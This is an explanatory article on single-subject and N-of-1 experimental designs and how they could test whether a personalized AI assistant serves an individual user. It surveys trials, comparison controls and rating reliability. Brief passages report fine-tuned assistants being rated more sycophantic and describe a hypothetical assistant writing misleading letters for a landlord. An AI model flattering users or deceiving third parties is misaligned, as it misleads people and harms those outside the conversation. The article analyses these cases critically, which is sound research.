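# Single-Subject Experimental Designs for Checking AI Alignment to an Individual User

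## Experiments on one person, and how AI assistants are personalized

Single-subject experiments are controlled experiments on one person at a time. The experimenter switches the person back and forth between two or more treatments, records an outcome each time, and compares the results. Doctors use them to choose drugs for individual patients, and psychologists and teachers use them to find out whether an intervention changes one person's behaviour. Companies now adapt AI assistants to individual users, which raises a similar question about whether the adaptation works for a particular user. An assistant is aligned to a user, roughly, if it acts as that user would want. An assistant that serves people well on average may still serve one of them badly.

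### The average and the individual

Much of the best medical evidence comes from randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign each patient to a treatment or a comparison, then subtract one group's average outcome from the other's. This difference can hide large variation in how individual patients respond. Suppose a drug improves half of all patients by ten points on a symptom scale and worsens the other half by ten. The average effect is zero, even though the drug affects everyone who takes it. A patient deciding whether to take it can't learn from that average which half she belongs to.

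*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) defines the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between two potential outcomes, the one that follows the treatment and the one that would have followed the alternative. Only one of them ever happens, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Observing the person more closely does not solve this problem. Trials on groups get round it by averaging over people, and experiments on one person do so by averaging over occasions.

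To see how, divide a stretch of one person's life into *m* periods. Write Y<sub>t</sub>(1) for the outcome in period *t* under the treatment and Y<sub>t</sub>(0) for the outcome in the same period under the alternative. The effect in that period is Y<sub>t</sub>(1) − Y<sub>t</sub>(0), and the within-person effect is the average of these differences over all the periods:

within-person effect = (1/*m*) × Σ<sub>t</sub> [Y<sub>t</sub>(1) − Y<sub>t</sub>(0)]

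We still observe only one of the two possible outcomes in each period. But if the treatment for each period is chosen at random, neither treatment is systematically assigned to better or worse weeks. The mean outcome in the treated periods minus the mean in the others is then an unbiased estimate of the within-person effect, as long as the treatment in one period does not affect the outcome in another.

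The within-person effect is an average over occasions, so it can hide differences between them, just as a group trial's average hides differences between people. For example, a drug might help on working days and do nothing at weekends. The estimate also applies to later months only if conditions in those months resemble those during the study.

Daza and colleagues tried the method on two members of their own team to test whether short sleep raises blood glucose. The experiment had eight three-day periods. In a treatment period, the participant slept no more than four hours on the first night and at least six on each of the next two, while in a control period the participant slept at least six hours on all three nights. Only one participant supplied enough data to analyse. A sensor took a reading every 14 minutes, producing thousands of measurements, but these covered only eight periods.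 The planned analysis found a small rise after short sleep, with a p-value of 0.023 (the probability of a difference at least that large if sleep had no effect). When the researchers revised their statistical model after seeing the data, the p-value became 0.66.

### Four designs

Researchers can arrange the switches in several ways. In the table below, A is the baseline or first treatment, and B is the intervention or second treatment. The lettering varies between fields. *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses A for the treatment under study.

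| Design | Example of a schedule | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| N-of-1 trial | AB, BA, BA, AB (chance sets the order within each pair) | The condition is stable, the effect starts within a period, and it fades when the treatment stops |
| ABAB reversal | AAAAAA, BBBBBB, AAAAAA, BBBBBB | The outcome moves back towards baseline when the intervention stops |
| Alternating treatments | A, B, B, A, B, A (one session or day each) | The effect comes and goes quickly enough to show in single sessions |
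| Multiple baseline | First setting AABBBB, second AAABBB, third AAAABB | The effect may be permanent, but it does not spread to settings still at baseline |

**The N-of-1 trial** is the medical version of a single-subject experiment. *Design and Implementation of N-of-1 Trials*, a handbook from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of a man with a chronic cough whose doctor cannot tell which of two antihistamines suits him better. They agree on eight one-week periods, four on each drug. The patient rates his cough from 1 to 5, his wife rates his coughing at night, and a separate scale measures his daytime sleepiness.

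The order of the weeks matters because a cough may clear up by itself. Suppose it improves by a tenth of a point each week whatever he takes. This drift alone would make drug B look 0.4 points better than drug A in the order AAAABBBB, 0.1 points better in ABABABAB, and no better in ABBABAAB. Randomization, the use of chance to set the order, also protects against influences that nobody thought of, but in a short trial coin tosses can produce AAAABBBB. Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians*, therefore recommend randomizing within blocks, such as successive pairs of periods, so that each treatment appears once in every pair.

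Blinding means keeping the patient, and if possible the doctor, from knowing which treatment is in use. In the cough trial, a pharmacist would put both drugs in identical capsules. The medical magazine Proto (2021) described a blinded trial of a man it called Noah, who was convinced that statins gave him muscle pain. Over a year, he spent four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four on neither. He felt so terrible in the first months, while taking the placebo, that he nearly left the trial. In the fourth month, on the statin, he felt fine.

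Carryover is an effect of one treatment that persists into the next period. Washout is a gap between treatments that lets carryover fade. A single drug can need gaps of different lengths for its different effects. Aspirin relieves pain for hours but raises the risk of bleeding for up to a week, so a trial with short gaps could measure the benefit correctly but attribute the harm to the wrong period. AHRQ advises against N-of-1 trials of treatments with long-lasting effects, and also of drugs that are slow to start working, such as methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, because the patient and doctor may tire of waiting. Acute conditions are unsuitable because they give no opportunity to switch treatments several times, and rapidly worsening conditions are poorly suited to deliberate experiment.

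**The ABAB reversal design** comes from psychology and education, where researchers usually take many measurements in each of a few long phases. A single change from A to B is weak evidence. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a stop-smoking programme that happens to begin when cigarette prices rise. If researchers withdraw the programme and then bring it back, coincidence becomes a less plausible explanation each time the behaviour changes with it. Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010), in *Single-case designs technical documentation*, written for a US clearinghouse of education research, require at least four phases and three demonstrations of the effect. They concede that three is a convention of the field with no formal basis.

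The effect of a treatment may only partly reverse when the treatment is withdrawn. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, reanalysed the case of a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury, whose therapists alternated standard occupational therapy with a newer method. Her average score for performing tasks rose from about 30 per cent in the first standard phase to 64 under the new method, fell only to 54 when the standard therapy returned, and rose to 86 when the new method came back. The score may have stayed above 30 because she kept what she had learned or because she was recovering anyway. The mean difference between the two therapies, about 33 points, therefore combines the effect of the new method with any lasting learning or recovery.

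**Alternating treatments designs** switch between treatments much faster, often from one day to the next, on a counterbalanced or random schedule. When the order is random, the design differs from an N-of-1 trial in little except the field it comes from. Researchers often limit how many times in a row the same treatment can occur. In another case that Tanious and Onghena reanalysed, a 23-year-old woman whose mood suffered on oral contraceptives took supplemental androgen in three menstrual cycles and a placebo in three, with no more than two of the same kind in a row. Her mood averaged 3.97 out of 5 on the placebo and 3.89 on the supplement, so she showed no sign of the benefit the researchers expected.

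Researchers use the **multiple baseline design** for effects they cannot undo. A person cannot unlearn a skill for an experiment, so the researcher starts the intervention at a different time for each behavior or setting and never withdraws it. Tanious and Onghena describe a patient whose therapist treats a fear of crowds first, then a fear of narrow spaces, then a fear of windowless rooms. If each fear subsides only when its own treatment begins, an outside event is an unlikely explanation. If all three subside at once, the researcher cannot tell whether the therapy generalized or the patient was getting better anyway. Researchers also stagger the start across several people, but the evidence then comes from the group as well as from each member.

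Like an N-of-1 trial, a crossover trial gives each patient both treatments in turn. But as Chatters and colleagues point out, its purpose is to estimate the average effect in a group, whereas an N-of-1 trial is meant to find the effect in each patient.

### From laced stockings to the asthma trial

Doctors compared treatments within one patient long before the method had a name. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) begins with an accidental comparison, which Richard Wiseman, a surgeon to Charles II, reported in 1676. Laced stockings had reduced the swelling in a patient's legs. The swelling returned after someone persuaded the patient to take the stockings off, and went down again when Wiseman restored them. A century later Caleb Parry switched 13 patients between varieties of rhubarb and found no advantage in the expensive Turkish kind. In 1800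 John Haygarth compared a fashionable metal device for rheumatism with a wooden imitation and showed that the device's effects came from the patients' imagination.

The modern form of the design, with a placebo, concealed order and many repetitions, appeared in 1953, when Lancelot Hogben and M. Sim gave one patient at least eight periods on each treatment. They argued that group trials leave out the individual variability that "may be of paramount interest in practice". Hardly any doctors noticed, so some accounts, including that of Chatters and colleagues, date the design to 1986, when Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues named it in *Determining Optimal Therapy*.

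The patient was a 65-year-old man whose asthma remained out of control on several drugs. He and Gordon Guyatt both suspected that one of the drugs was making him ill. They tested it and theophylline, which neither suspected, against placebos. Neither knew which capsules were which, and the patient kept a diary of his symptoms. He stopped the trial after two pairs of periods on theophylline and placebo because the difference was plain to him. When the doctors checked which capsules he had taken, they found that he had been much worse on theophylline. He stayed better without it, on a lower dose of steroids.

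With only two pairs, theophylline would have come out worse in both one time in four even if it had made no difference. The case is still persuasive because the difference was large and the improvement lasted after the trial. Despite this result, the design spread slowly, and *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* points to a lack of evidence that using it improves outcomes over usual care.

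### How an assistant adapts to its user

An AI assistant is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, together with the software around it. Developers usually train the model further on people's judgments of its answers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the target of this ordinary training as the mean, over all users, of what each user would prefer. If one user strongly wants technical detail and another just as strongly wants none, their preferences average out to indifference, as with the drug that helps half the patients and harms the rest.

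Personalization gives the model information about the user as well as the question. Guan and colleagues sort the methods by the form in which the system holds that information, and most of what users meet in practice fits one of four descriptions:

- **Custom instructions.** The user writes down some standing wishes, such as "keep it short" or "I am a nurse", and the software adds this text to every request.
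- **Memory of past chats.** The system stores earlier conversations, or notes on them, in a database, and retrieves what seems relevant to the new request.
- **Learned user representations.** A separate program condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, which the model takes in along with the words of the request.
- **Fine-tuning.** The developer adjusts some of the model's own parameters on data from this user, so that the user in effect has a private version of the model.

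The simplest mathematical model represents a user's preferences as a list of weights between −1 and 1, one for each quality an answer can have. The user's judgment of an answer is the sum of each weight times the answer's rating on that quality. If a user has a weight of 0.8 for practical examples and −0.5 for theory, an answer rated 0.9 for practical examples and 0.2 for theory scores 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. An answer with those ratings reversed scores 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.29, so a system using these weights would choose the first.

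The system usually has to infer the weights. In one example from the survey, a management consultant complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical. From this and similar signs, the system infers that if she asks about blockchain, she will prefer a comparison with a shared notebook to an account of hashing functions. The inference may be wrong, or it may hold for technology but not for other subjects. Guan and colleagues note that preferences can change with context, but that most existing studies assume they stay constant.

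The differences between the four methods that matter most for an experiment are who can switch the adaptation off and whether it stays the same. A user can delete custom instructions in a moment, but usually only the developer can replace a learned representation or a fine-tuned model with the generic version, meaning the same assistant without the adaptation. Memory grows with use, so unless someone freezes it, the personalized version after a month will differ from the one the user began to test.

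Developers and researchers mostly evaluate personalization without involving the individual user it is meant for. Benchmarks give a model stored user profiles or histories and check whether its answers match what those users wrote or chose. In other studies, a second language model simulates a user with specified tastes and grades the replies. Both methods are cheap and easy to repeat, but a simulated user has only the preferences written into its description, and a benchmark score is an average over profiles. Experiments with real users, including a large one on personalized fine-tuning, also average over their participants. A good result from any of these methods makes it more likely that the adaptation will help a given user, but does not show that it does.

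N-of-1 trials already appear in the AI literature, though in a different role. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes that a large model suggest a treatment for a patient and that an N-of-1 trial then test that treatment. A user, or a developer acting for that user, might be able to test a personalized assistant in the same way, on that user alone. The user would work with the personalized version in some periods and the generic version in others, in random order and without knowing which was which, and would record how well each one served.

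## What it means for an assistant to be aligned to one user

Suppose a user completes such a trial and rates the personalized version eight points higher, on average, than the generic one. She would like to conclude that the assistant is aligned to her. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Random switching between the versions identifies the average difference that personalization made for this user.
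2. The comparison isolates tailoring to this user, so nothing else explains the difference.
3. The ratings track her interests, so a version she rates higher also serves her better.
4. The effect lasts beyond the trial.

If random switching does not identify the effect, the personalized version may have gained its eight points only because it happened to run in her better weeks. If the comparison does not isolate tailoring, the improvement is real, but any user might have got it from the same changes. If the ratings do not reflect her interests, the assistant may please her without doing her any good. If the effect fades, she will keep using the assistant based on evidence that no longer applies.

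Even if all four premises hold, a trial can show only which of two versions serves a user better, and both may serve her badly. To call the assistant aligned, and not just better aligned than the alternative, she also needs a standard for what is good enough, which the trial does not supply.

### What random switching identifies

A user's rating on a given day depends on the assistant, on the user, and on whatever else is happening that day. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, write this as an equation for the outcome at time *k*:

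Y<sub>k</sub> = f(A<sub>k</sub>, U, ε<sub>k</sub>)

Here A<sub>k</sub> is the treatment at that time, and U stands for everything about the person at the start of the trial that affects all the measurements. The last term, ε<sub>k</sub>, covers passing influences on a single measurement, such as a thunderstorm during a blood pressure reading. A trial on one person holds U fixed, so the difference between the two average outcomes estimates an effect for people with exactly that U, which in practice means only that person.

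The equation relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that there is no carryover, since earlier treatments do not appear in the equation. The second is stationarity, which means that the function f and the distribution of ε stay the same throughout the trial. If both assumptions hold, the effect is the same at every point in the trial, and the simple difference in means is unbiased even without a randomized order. If ratings drift over time, as in the cough example, the order needs to be randomized.

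A user's ratings of an AI assistant are likely to drift. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire. All three groups rated the chatbot as more useful and more competent from session to session, and personalization did not make the ratings rise faster. A user who switched on personalization after a week with a generic assistant could easily have credited it with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

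The equation also defines the effect as the difference between always having the treatment and never having it. A user choosing a permanent setting wants to know this difference. A trial that alternates between versions measures it only if the personalized version works as well in short stretches as in continuous use, which is doubtful for an assistant that learns from each conversation.

### Three comparisons and three claims

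When two versions of an assistant produce different results, anything that differs between them could be the cause, so the choice of comparison can decide the result. Health researchers found this problem with messages that encourage exercise. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* found that messages tailored to the recipient significantly increased activity in all six studies that compared them with no message or a message about something else. Tailored messages did so in only one of six studies that compared them with a generic message about exercise.

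For a personalized assistant, there are three comparisons worth making, and each supports a different claim.

- **The generic version.** A win shows that the user is better off with personalization on than off.
- **A version trained on many people's preferences.** A win shows that adapting to the individual adds something to adapting to people in general.
- **The other-user control**, meaning the assistant adapted to a different person. A win shows that it matters to this user whose preferences the system learned.

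Personalization can raise a user's ratings even if the system has learned nothing about her. Suppose it only makes the assistant's replies longer and friendlier, which nearly everyone likes. The user rates the personalized version above the generic one in period after period, and a well-run trial confirms that the difference is real, but the same change would have pleased almost any other user just as much.

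Dividing the user's average rating into parts shows how the other two comparisons turn out in this case. Let *g* be her rating of the generic version, *c* the value of changes that everyone likes, *t* the value to her of changes made for her in particular, and *t′* the value to her of changes made for someone else. If these parts add up and the adapted versions share the same *c*, the personalized version scores *g + c + t*, the pooled version *g + c*, and the other-user control *g + c + t′*. The personalized version then leads the generic version by *c + t*, the pooled version by *t*, and the other-user control by *t − t′*. The table gives invented ratings for three cases.

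| Case | Generic | Pooled | Other-user | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, friendlier style only | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Real tailoring | 60 | 66 | 64 | 70 |
| Ordinary user, unusual other user | 60 | 66 | 58 | 66 |

In the first row, the personalized version beats the generic one by six points and ties with the other two. The second row shows the result a developer hopes for. In the third row, the user's tastes are close to the average, so adapting to her adds nothing to pooled training. But the other user wants every answer in the language of contracts, which this user dislikes, so the personalized version still beats the other-user control by eight points. To show that tailoring helps this user, the personalized version must therefore beat the pooled version, not just the other-user control.

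A user who only wants to know whether to leave personalization on may not care what produced a six-point gain, but the source affects whether she needs to share her data. Personalization usually requires her conversations or personal details. If a pooled version would serve her equally well, she could get the same benefit without handing them over.

What one user wants overlaps a good deal with what everyone wants, so it is often possible to pick the answer a user would prefer without knowing anything about that user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers to users' questions, one that met the particular user's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Human evaluators gave both high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria scored them about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5. The researchers then used reward models,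 programs that judge the quality of answers, to pick the better answer with no information about the user. The best model picked the user's answer about 76 per cent of the time in its strongest subject area, where guessing would give 50. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal and general criteria. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, by roughly a quarter to two-thirds of a point, which may have made the user's answer easier to pick.

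### The PRISM-X experiment

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared individual adaptation with both a generic model and a pooled one, using real people as judges. In 2023, 1,500 participants from 75 countries had rated the answers of 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to try four models:

- a base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with only its maker's ordinary training;
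- a pooled model, which the researchers made by fine-tuning the base model on the ratings of all PRISM participants together;
- an individual model, fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a record of who had given them;
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant with each request.

The individual model differed between participants only in its learned user representation, a set of ten vectors (lists of numbers) for each person. For the prompted model, the researchers randomly varied whether the description included a summary of the person's preferences in addition to demographic facts, and whether the underlying model was smaller or larger.

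Each participant completed four trials. One was a free conversation, and the others were about the participant's values, a controversial issue, and emotional wellbeing, which the original dataset had not covered. In each trial, the participant typed an opening request, saw the replies of all four models side by side, and chose a favourite. They then continued talking to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. The models had anonymous labels and appeared in random positions.

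| Model | Share of first choices | Rating after the conversation, compared with base (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The individual model clearly beat the base model. It beat the pooled model, which was trained on other people's preferences as well as the user's own, by a much smaller margin of 1.46 points, so pooled training accounted for about three-quarters of the gain over the base model. The margin over the pooled model was statistically significant in the ratings, borderline in the first choices, and not significant in the final rankings.

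The prompted model did worse than no personalization, largely because its replies were shorter. Kirk and colleagues warn against judging prompting by this result, because they used small open models and simple, unoptimized prompts. They expect prompting to work better on leading commercial models. Still, personalization can fail even the easiest of the three comparisons. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) showed annotators pairs of answers from five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The annotators judged 54.6 per cent of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. However, they were not the users the answers were personalized for, and they agreed with each other only modestly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the user should ideally be the judge.

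PRISM-X also comes close to an example of the longer, friendlier assistant. The opening replies of the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen. When the researchers adjusted for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. They take this as a sign that individual adaptation does more than lengthen replies. That may be right, but the adjusted comparison is with the base model, so the remaining advantage could come partly from other qualities that everybody likes.

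The researchers used another language model to grade responses on a ten-point scale. The fine-tuned models gave more specific answers, by 0.46 points, were more sycophantic (given to flattery and excessive agreement), by 0.50, and behaved more like a friend than a tool, by 0.63. With length held constant, participants' ratings were 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.25 higher for sycophancy and 1.11 higher for friend-like behaviour. If these associations are causal, specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the fine-tuned models' advantage, sycophancy for 1.1 and friend-like behaviour for 0.7.

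The margin between the individual and pooled models may be small because people want much the same things from an assistant. It may also be small because, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, participants returned to the subjects they had raised two years earlier, on which the pooled model had already learned from people like them. The margin is an average over 530 people, and four trials per person are too few to show who gained and who lost.

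The experiment had no other-user control, though one would have been easy to add by giving each participant someone else's ten vectors.

### Choosing the other user

The value of an other-user control depends on who the other user is. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a system that sorts news articles into 15 categories, helped by six earlier articles from the user's history. The system was right 79.4 per cent of the time with the user's own history and 69.2 per cent with a randomly chosen person's. A system trained to work without any history scored 77.1 per cent, so the user's own history added only 2.3 points. Most of the ten-point gap came from the wrong history lowering accuracy, as in the third row of the invented ratings, so the gap is not strong evidence that the system had learned something personal.

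Much of that harm arose because a random person's articles are usually about other subjects. Reducing each history to six category labels, with no text, still reproduced 86 per cent of the gap. When the researchers replaced the random person with someone who had a similar history, the advantage of the user's own history fell to 3.6 points. In a further experiment on people whose data the system had not seen in training, the advantage over a similar user was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

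These figures measure accuracy on one benchmark task and include no user ratings, but they can still inform the choice of control in a trial. If a software engineer compares her assistant with one adapted to a pastry chef, she will probably prefer her own because the chef's version keeps bringing up baking. A better control is an assistant adapted to another engineer with a history of about the same length. But if the other engineer shares her preferences as well as her subjects, the two versions will tie even though the adaptation works, and the tie will show only that she did not need her own version. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar series of controls, from closely matched records to a stranger's whole profile, and cautions that even these comparisons do not isolate a causal effect of user identity.

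The generic version must be chosen with the same care. When Romanova and colleagues also removed the history from the system that had learned to rely on it, the history appeared to add 4.8 points instead of 2.3, because the system had never been trained to work without it. A user who tests her assistant by switching off its memory may similarly be comparing it with an impaired assistant instead of a good generic one.

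Developers often change other things along with the personal information. In the five-day experiment with relationship advice, participants whose chatbot had a memory were less inclined to take its advice after the first session, when that memory was still empty. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the instructions as a possible cause, because both personalized chatbots were told how to tailor their replies and the generic one was not. Extra text in a request can also change a model's answers, regardless of what it says. For this reason, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares personal profiles with neutral text as well as with bare demographic facts.

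The user's beliefs are another possible confounder. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, 102 adults received painful heat on the forearm while a sham machine supposedly relieved it. Those told that the machine was tuned to their genes and physiology reported more relief than those told only that it worked. A user who knows which version of an assistant is personalized may likewise rate it higher for being personalized.

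### Preferences and interests

Even if a sound comparison shows that tailoring an assistant raises a user's ratings, whether the assistant is better aligned to her depends on what it should be aligned with. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as candidates. These can easily conflict. Suppose a student instructs an assistant to write her essay, intending to pass the course. She reveals a preference when she picks an assistant that writes the essay over one that asks her questions about it. If she knew how the final exam would go, she might prefer the other assistant. She also has an interest in learning to write, whether or not she thinks about it.

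A trial that asks for a rating after each conversation measures something close to revealed preference, and there is a good argument for measuring nothing more. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that adapting to individuals respects their autonomy to define their own preferences and values, whereas a uniform model imposes the dominant ones. Anyone who overrules a user's ratings to serve her interests is also imposing a judgment on her, and has to justify doing so.

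The opposing argument is that momentary preference is a poor guide to what benefits a person. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe current training methods as assuming the opposite. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who worked faster with AI at first but gradually lost some of their expertise. The specialists' satisfaction in the first months would not have revealed this loss. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers aligning AI with people's interests instead, and notes that such a system would not help a user to harm herself. But someone must then say what her interests are, and philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or the ability to exercise basic human capabilities.

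*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those things but are not themselves the target of alignment. The paper also distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A user may find a reply excellent as encouragement and still prefer one that mentioned a flaw in her business plan. PRISM-X asked participants to rate each conversation according to their preferences, which left them to decide which kind of judgment to give.

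Asking the user to judge the assistant later is one way to take her interests seriously and still leave her in charge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this reflective endorsement, the degree to which a person still supports a whole course of events when judging it by the preferences she has at the end. In a trial, the user could look back after some weeks at what she did with each version and say which she is glad to have used. The paper acknowledges that her answer depends on when she gives it. A more serious problem is that the assistant may have helped form the preferences by which she now judges it. For example, a user may look back with approval on an agreeable assistant because she has grown used to constant agreement.

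Considered preferences seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years before, 92 per cent agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made some edits. This gives limited support to the premise that an effect lasts, because a user's tasks, her skills and the assistant may all change even if her general wishes do not.

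### Limits that a user's approval does not remove

A landlord might use a personalized assistant to write to his tenants. The assistant has learned that he likes letters that exaggerate his legal rights, and he rates it above every alternative. He would still prefer it after a year's reflection, because the letters work. Most people would still hesitate to call the assistant aligned, because the letters mislead the tenants, who had no part in the ratings.

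Writers on personalization generally deal with such cases by setting limits. Guan and colleagues have the system satisfy personal preferences only within the bounds of the universal values of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Gârbacea argues strongly for individual preferences but also wants to keep universal safety constraints. On this view, an assistant is aligned to a user if it serves her considered interests without deceiving her or harming other people.

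A trial on one user cannot show whether the assistant's answers are true or whether they harm other people, because its outcomes come from the user, who may not know that an answer was false and may not mind that it hurt somebody else. The developer has to check for both separately, with tests that do not depend on the user's approval, and should do so before the trial starts.

People can disagree about where the bounds lie. One example in the survey by Guan and colleagues is the question of what happens after death. The preferred answer describes the end of brain activity for a user who wants scientific explanations, and promises eternal life through faith in Christ for a user who wants spiritual guidance. The survey treats both answers as compatible with honesty. Some readers will agree, reasoning that each user knows what kind of answer she asked for. Others will say that an assistant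 that makes incompatible claims to different people is telling them what they want to hear.

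## What to measure, and whether a user's ratings can be trusted

A trial on one user uses her ratings as evidence of how well each version of an assistant serves her, which works only if the ratings are reliable and valid. A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives roughly the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

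### Noise and bias in one person's ratings

To see what each fault does to a trial, write a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = V + b + e

V is how well the assistant really served the user on that occasion, b is a bias in her judgment, and e is random error. Using P for the personalized version's averages and G for the generic version's, the difference between the two average ratings is

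(V<sub>P</sub> − V<sub>G</sub>) + (b<sub>P</sub> − b<sub>G</sub>) + what remains of the random error

Random error shrinks as the user makes more judgments, so a trial takes longer if her ratings are unreliable. Researchers who study a group can also recruit more people so that any one person's erratic ratings matter less, but in a single-user trial every rating comes from the same person.

Running the trial longer does not reduce bias, but bias cancels out if it is the same for both versions. A user who adds ten points to every rating still gives the right difference between them, just as a scale that reads five kilograms too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. Bias distorts the comparison when one version provokes more of it than the other. If a user likes flattery and the personalized version flatters her more, b<sub>P</sub> exceeds b<sub>G</sub>, and the difference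 looks like better service.

### Five candidate outcomes

| Outcome | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers to the same request the user prefers | She judges the answers before she has used either |
| Rating | Her impression of a whole conversation or day | The meaning of a score can drift over weeks |
| Task result | Time taken, errors made, or success at something checkable | Many uses of an assistant have no checkable result |
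| Later endorsement or regret | Whether she stands by what she did with the assistant's help | Other events also affect how things turned out |
| Behaviour | Time spent, return visits, answers copied | The same behaviour can have opposite causes |

People sometimes choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher score, so choices and ratings are not interchangeable. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the human judgments that developers use to train AI models, points out that psychologists have known of such reversals since the 1970s. In PRISM-X, ratings and rankings also gave slightly different results. Researchers therefore need to choose one of the two measures before a trial starts.

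Behaviour is the easiest outcome to record but the hardest to interpret. A user may spend forty minutes with an assistant because it is helping her or because she has to keep correcting it. Counts of work done can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that AI coding tools increased coding activity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent a larger share of it back for revision.

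### Users judging answers based on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which users judged answers to their own queries. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account that compiled a profile of them and a list of their recent queries, and then added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers' software retrieved nine entries from these memories. One of three models, chosen at random, answered the query twice, once with the entries and once without. The participant saw both answers side by side and rated which they would prefer to receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

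The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions pushed the model to use the memories. The conservative prompt limited their use to cases where they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary prompt called for them where relevant, and the aggressive prompt encouraged them wherever possible. After discarding incomplete and careless work, they had 821 judgments from 87 people.

| Prompt | Preferred memory | About the same | Preferred no memory |
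|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |

Answers with memory were not clearly better under the ordinary prompt, and they did worst when the model used memory most readily. In one case, a user asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory scheduled the main work for noon because her profile listed that as her most productive time. She rated the answer without memory much better and gave no reason.

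The result also depended on the model. Under the ordinary prompt, users of Claude Opus 5 preferred memory in 48.1 per cent of comparisons and no memory in 36.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 30.7 and 59.5 per cent. A user who tests memory in one assistant therefore learns little about memory in another.

These percentages do not measure how often memory helps in everyday use. A language model had screened about 100 pairs of answers per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences traceable to memory. Without this screening, the answers in many pairs would have been nearly identical, and ties would probably have been more common. The instructions also told participants that the answers differed in how they used memory, so participants could have voted according to whether they like an assistant that remembers them. Each participant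 gave fewer than ten usable judgments on average, which is too few to tell which of them benefited from memory.

Automatic judges' choices differed from the users'. On the 291 pairs where users had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, which was given the query, the memories and both answers, chose it 67.2 per cent of the time. It agreed with the user on 58.1 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 55.0 per cent it would have reached by always choosing the answer without memory. Skywork, a specialized reward model, chose the answer with memory in 81.1 per cent of pairs when given the memories and 19.6 per cent when not. A developer who replaced the user with such a model could therefore reverse the result by including or leaving out the memories.

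The researchers then trained their own model on the users' judgments. It predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data with 72.8 per cent accuracy. The number of headings in an answer and its length had the most weight, ahead of the relevance of the memories. Some users may find a long answer with headings easier to use, but a preference for headings is not evidence that the assistant has understood the user.

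To check reliability, ten participants judged a total of 75 of their pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0 per cent). Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called an answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better, but this gap could be due to chance because there were so few pairs.

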